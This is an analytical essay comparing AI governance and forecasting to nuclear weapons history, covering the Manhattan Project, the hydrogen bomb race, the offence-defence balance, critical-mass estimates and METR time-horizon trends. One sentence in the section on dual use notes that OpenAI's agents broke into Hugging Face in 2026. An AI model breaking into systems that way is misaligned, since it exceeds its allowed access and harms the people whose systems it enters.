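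Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee of senior officials, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a big mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from scientists. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the surrender terms and given a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and General Groves fired many of the signatories.

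The government did consult some scientists. In June 1945 it asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton whether a harmless demonstration of the bomb might persuade Japan to surrender, and they reluctantly concluded that it would not. Listening to scientists would not have settled the matter, since they disagreed. Barak does not discuss whether they should have refused the work, or what they owed the public once they had done it.

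### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, the government asked its scientific advisers whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Their committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, unanimously advised against it, but Truman overruled them. The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, later wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their advice had been basically correct.

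Barak says people who wanted an "all out" programme used inflated estimates of Soviet strength, and he blames secrecy. The estimates were certainly inflated. A Defense Department memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian argued that the United States had to assume the Soviets "may be as far along as we are." In February 1950 General Herbert Loper suggested that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one. Rhodes reports in *Dark Sun*, his history of the hydrogen bomb, that the Soviets had five atomic bombs at the end of that year and the Americans had 298.

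Barak does not say whose secrecy he means. The Americans were guessing because the Soviets hid their work. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953. Greater American openness would not have helped unless Stalin had been more open too.

The estimates also seem to have affected the size of the programme more than the decision to have one. In November 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had already told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead, and Rhodes thinks he never seriously considered refusing. The Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out effort on 24 February, according to PBS, and Truman ordered one on 10 March, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor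 to one of the Oak Ridge plants.

By then officials in Washington had also learned about Fuchs, who had confessed in London in late January. Holloway thinks the confession came too late to affect Truman's first decision, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says it definitely influenced the second. American officials were frightened by the gaps in their own knowledge as well as by what the Soviets might have stolen.

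The Soviet side fits Barak's account even less well. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. He acted in February 1950, after reports of Truman's announcement, and Stalin signed the decrees authorizing the work that month. Truman's public statement accelerated the race, and he might have gained some time by saying nothing.

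### Proposals for a secret AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warned that China would respond to a US attempt to gain a decisive lead, possibly by sabotaging the project or escalating the conflict. They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on their AI infrastructure deters both sides from a bid for dominance.

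The history of the bomb supports part of their warning. A rival would probably learn of such a project, as Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project. But Stalin knew for years and did little until he had proof that the weapon worked. China's government would need less persuading, because it can already see what AI does.

In July 2026 Barak described an AI arms race in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* In his scenario, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars the public from all new models. Only AI laboratories and national security agencies can use the best systems, and rumours spread about what those systems can do. China stops releasing open models and starts its own secret programme. Barak compares the atmosphere to the hydrogen bomb race, "with both sides driven by fear of the other." Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage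 and is tempted to strike first.

Barak wants the public to keep its access to advanced models, which would make such a race less likely. He also wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep their "qualitative edge" over China, mainly by building more computing and energy capacity. He hopes both countries can prosper, but these aims conflict because China cannot be sure what the United States would do with its lead.

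In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, under which it would give up its own bombs only after controls on other countries were in place. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to object in the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

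### Will every weapon be built?

In his 2023 essay, Barak concluded from the hydrogen bomb that "any war-making device that can be built will be built", including those that could only serve to wipe out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied on LessWrong with a list of counterexamples. They were various bioweapons, nuclear weapons more powerful than existing hydrogen bombs, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would spew radiation, warships in space and weapons based on genetic engineering.

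Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The United States gave up on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced a long test flight of one in October 2025. Larger bombs are a stronger counterexample. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 100-megaton bomb design at half power, and no country has tested a bigger bomb since.

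Ord describes another weapon that nobody built. In 1943 American scientists worked out which radioactive materials would best poison an enemy's food, because they feared Germany might do the same. They stopped when further analysis suggested Germany was unlikely to try. Barak's rule would be more accurate if it said that governments tend to build the weapons they fear a rival will have.

He ends his essay more hopefully, writing that "Technology might be inevitable, but the way we use it isn't." He says the world was not bound to have more than 3,000 thermonuclear missiles ready to launch. He says it was also not bound to have only nine countries with nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or to go that long without anyone using one in war again.

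The figure of nine also counts against his rule about weapons, since many more countries could have built a bomb and chose not to. It is harder to explain why nobody has used one since 1945. A commenter on the essay attributed this to luck, because peace had depended two or three times on the good sense of individuals. Holloway gives political leaders some of the credit. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev each knew that the other understood what a nuclear war would mean, and he thinks this helped restrain them during the Cuban missile crisis.

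The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also helped keep the number of nuclear states low. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and its other members promise not to build one. The other four nuclear states are outside it. Barak thought in 2026 that entrenching the countries that had already tested was worth accepting for nuclear weapons, but that AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues add that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from joining them. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

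## Two ways in which AI is not like the bomb

Barak calls the atomic bomb an "instrument of death", which only becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. In his Windows on Theory essay, he argues that AI is different because it is a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and harmful uses. A more capable AI can also be safer. His example is the self-driving car, which causes fewer accidents as its software improves.

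The bomb did have some peaceful uses. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, including one that put out a burning gas well in 1966. But little came of this, and Barak acknowledges that nuclear fission in general is dual-use. His example from AI is an easy one because the carmaker, the passenger and the pedestrian all want the same thing. But OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in 2026 only because they were so capable.

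### Attackers and defenders

In other fields AI helps both attackers and defenders, and the question is which it helps more, known as the offence-defence balance. Barak's main example is software security. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in programs, but vendors can use it to find and fix the same flaws first. He thinks vendors gain most in obscure features that get little attention from developers, such as the heartbeat extension to TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2012 a programmer introduced an error, Heartbleed, into a popular version of this feature. It remained there for two years and let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

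In 2023 Barak would not say whether offense or defense had the advantage. By July 2026, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he thought cybersecurity was "probably defense-dominated". Companies neglect security because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell better. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can afford both. AI may also make it practical to prove mathematically that large programs behave as intended. And it could give a hospital or city hall a virtual security team that installs updates and monitors the network all night.

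The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

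Defenders would prefer the opposite, because they benefit most from finding flaws: each fix protects everyone who installs it. A working attack helps them decide which flaws to fix first, but it helps attackers more. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use a model that is good at exploitation to attack anyone who has not yet updated. Many servers still had Heartbleed years after the fix came out. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends heavily on how fast people install fixes, a chore that Barak hopes AI will take over.

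In his 2023 comparison, Barak assumed that attackers and defenders have equally strong AI. Project Glasswing gave defenders the stronger model, which is the kind of help Barak favours. But their head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing was also limited to selected organisations, so it missed most of the small ones that Barak worries about. Defenders may well win in the long run, but the events of 2026 do not show this yet, and Barak thinks attackers may adopt new tools sooner.

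Barak is less sure about biology. In 2023 he wrote that AI could help design biological weapons but could also help prepare vaccines in advance. In 2026 he added that besides knowledge, attackers need materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection. But knowledge, which AI can supply, may be the main obstacle to biological weapons.

*Which Future?*, by the physicist Nielsen (2026), argues that developers cannot just remove the dangerous part of an AI model. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, on about 128,000 genomes, but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The finished model is very bad at producing viruses that infect people. Nielsen thinks anyone could undo this with further training, and that companies will have good reasons to, because gene therapy uses viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. He concludes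 that a deep enough understanding of nature is always dual-use.

Barak's last case is disinformation. AI can fake a video or tailor a misleading message to one reader, but it can also help social media companies detect fakes, and cryptographic signatures can show where a recording came from. An unsigned video may still be real, so signatures help honest publishers more than they hurt dishonest ones. They also don't stop misleading arguments that contain no forgery. In 2023 Barak left open whether AI would do more to spread disinformation or to counter it, and in July 2026 he listed disinformation among the pressures that could erode trust in society.

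### Relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Barak argued more generally that the damage an agent can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago such a country might have ruled the world, but today it is poor and isolated. By the same reasoning, a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be much less dangerous in a world where many equally capable systems worked for the defence. The danger depends on how much computing power goes to each side.

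This is why he rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which suggests that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak expects well-behaved AI systems to discover any such technology first, which would leave time to prepare. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are an example of the early discovery he hopes for. But people do not always use the time to prepare. Barak notes in the same essay that researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a common cryptographic tool, in 1996, and that many systems still used it in 2020.

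Nielsen argues that AI may speed up the discovery of threats, but defending against them often requires a whole society to change, and institutions change slowly. He compares the problem to fire, which is much easier to start than to guard against. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. North Korea is also a doubtful example. Much richer countries have failed to disarm it, partly because even a weak state can do terrible damage with a few bombs.

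The same disagreement lies behind Barak's attack on a saying of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky says that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months. Barak complains that this "fetishizes intelligence". He points out that Genghis Khan destroyed large parts of the world without advanced science, and that Hitler and Stalin were not the cleverest people of their time. Oppenheimer succeeded at Los Alamos partly because he looked after his scientists' feelings, and he set aside time every week for the difficult Edward Teller. Barak adds that technology also helps defenders, so nobody knows whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous.

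In his LessWrong reply to the essay, Kokotajlo wrote that Yudkowsky surely knew all this. He asked whether Barak would still object if the saying were that the chance of a randomly chosen person being able to destroy the world, if they wanted to, doubles every eighteen months. This version does not mention intelligence, and Genghis Khan is not a counterexample to it, because he needed an army. Barak's point about defenders still applies, because the chance need not rise if defenders improve as fast as attackers.

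### How well physicists predicted the bomb

The other difference Barak sees is that the bomb was hard to build but fairly easy to predict. He says several physicists worked out its rough size and power with pen and paper, while nobody can do the same for future AI systems.

The most important number was the critical mass of uranium-235. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. From 1943 Los Alamos calculated the critical radius of a bare sphere, the size at which the chain reaction just sustains itself, with the formula

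r = (π/√3) · f / (n · √((ν − 1) · σF · σT))

Here n is the number of atoms per unit volume and ν is the average number of neutrons each fission releases. The cross sections σF and σT measure how big a target a nucleus presents to a neutron, σF for fission and σT for almost all collisions. The correction factor f is 1 / (1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σF/σT). Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the critical mass. If physicists overestimate σF by a factor of four, they underestimate the critical mass by a factor of more than eight.

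In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the first estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235 and got 0.6 kilograms. The correct figure is 46 kilograms. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, by the Los Alamos physicist Chadwick (2021), traces the error to the fission cross section, which Frisch and Peierls took to be 10 barns when it is about 1.2. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that counted every kind of collision in natural uranium. With the modern cross section and their other numbers, the 1943 formula gives about 68 kilograms.

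| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | British government's MAUD committee | 9 kg (likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | about 60 kg |
| Modern value | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

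Calculation alone was therefore not enough. The estimates improved because physicists measured the cross sections in the laboratory, and even the good figure of 1943 was partly luck. They still had the fission cross section too high and the number of neutrons too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. In Germany, Heisenberg mentioned figures from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). This explains his disbelief after Hiroshima, when he could not imagine how the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

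Frisch and Peierls predicted the explosion itself much more accurately. Their estimate of 10 kilotons was within about a factor of two of the yields of both wartime bombs, as Lestone and Rosen (2021) note in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*. They were also partly lucky, because the bomb they imagined had only a few kilograms of uranium and would not have exploded. But their theory was sound, and three other groups later found formulas of the same form, apparently without knowing of theirs.

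The hydrogen bomb was harder to predict. When the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, planners expected 6 megatons and got 15. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the exact reason remains classified, but Nielsen gives the usual explanation. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers thought only lithium-6 would react, but the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

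Bravo's yield was within an order of magnitude of its prediction, but Koon, another test in the same series, produced 110 kilotons when its designers had expected 1.5 megatons. Bravo did far more harm than Koon. It exploded on a coral islet and spread so much radioactive debris that 236 Marshall Islanders had to leave their homes. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

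Barak's "order-of-magnitude" is a fair description of estimates of the fission bomb's power, and of estimates of its critical mass made after 1940 if one allows for their wide ranges. It overstates the accuracy of the first critical-mass estimate, which was 77 times too low. Still, Frisch and Peierls could calculate before anyone had built a reactor that a single bomb might destroy much of a city, and no comparable calculation exists for AI.

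### How well people have predicted AI

Since 2023, AI developers have been best at predicting training loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But developers can infer little from loss about what a model can do.

Benchmark scores are more informative, and Barak thinks people can predict them fairly reliably in the near term. The trends hold until developers find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows several measures rising faster from about 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

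The length of task that a model can complete is a closer measure of practical usefulness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks, then worked out the task length at which a model failed half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would within five years handle many software tasks that take a person a month.

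The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and, at the old rate, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in the autumn of 2027. METR was right that growth would be exponential but underestimated its speed.

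Other forecasters also misjudged the pace. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but it did not happen. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

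The horizon itself is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

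AI's effects on the world have been the hardest to predict. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error. Much valuable work lacks such answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, the researchers found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can replace a researcher for three days. Barak made a similar distinction in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, where he expected AI to reach "AGI level" in technical ability within two to four years but thought its effects on the economy and society would take significantly longer.

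### Are surveys of experts worthless?

Barak complains that people cover up this ignorance with opinion polls of scientists, which produce statements like "there is X% likelihood of outcome Y". He calls this "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the form of science without the substance. Like the physicists' calculations, the polls give numbers, but those numbers aren't based on a theory.

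The best-known surveys give him some support. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions ought to mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no worked-out theory to base their answers on.

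The best defence of such surveys is that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway. Without a survey, they will rely on whichever experts they happen to know, and may not learn how much the others disagree. Surveys also put forecasts on record, so people can check them later. The physicists gave odds too. In October 1941 James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, told American visitors that with pure uranium-235 there was a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction. He had measurements and a theory to support that number, which AI researchers mostly lack, so surveys of them are better evidence of how uncertain they are than of when anything will happen.

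### What the differences imply

Barak treats AI's unpredictability as a reason to be careful with the comparison. Kokotajlo agreed that AI is more complex than the bomb but drew the more worrying conclusion that people who understand less about what they are building are more likely to make mistakes about safety and control. A commenter on Windows on Theory suggested that a better analogy would be the discovery of fission before Newton or Galileo.

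Barak gives a partial answer in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. People already control companies and large programs that nobody fully understands, by setting rules and checking compliance. Developers can also test a model thousands of times, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo learned about lithium-7 from one explosion. But tests of today's models are a poor guide to much more capable ones if new abilities are as hard to foresee as Barak says. Bravo's designers understood their subject far better than AI developers understand theirs, and they still missed a reaction that more than doubled the yield.

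Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, argues that the comparison is useful partly because the differences are instructive. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics replied that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, so some researchers suggested monitoring the chips that AI runs on. Monitoring chips also has limits, because chips are not radioactive and a trained model can be copied, which has no nuclear equivalent. Hatz adds that nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between states, and that proposals as bold as Bohr's make ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

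One could defend almost any analogy this way, so the differences have to be specific enough to change a decision. Barak's point about prediction is specific enough. The agency's inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Regulators have no such number for AI. Some set limits by the amount of computation used in training, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year, and nobody can calculate in advance what that model will be able to do.
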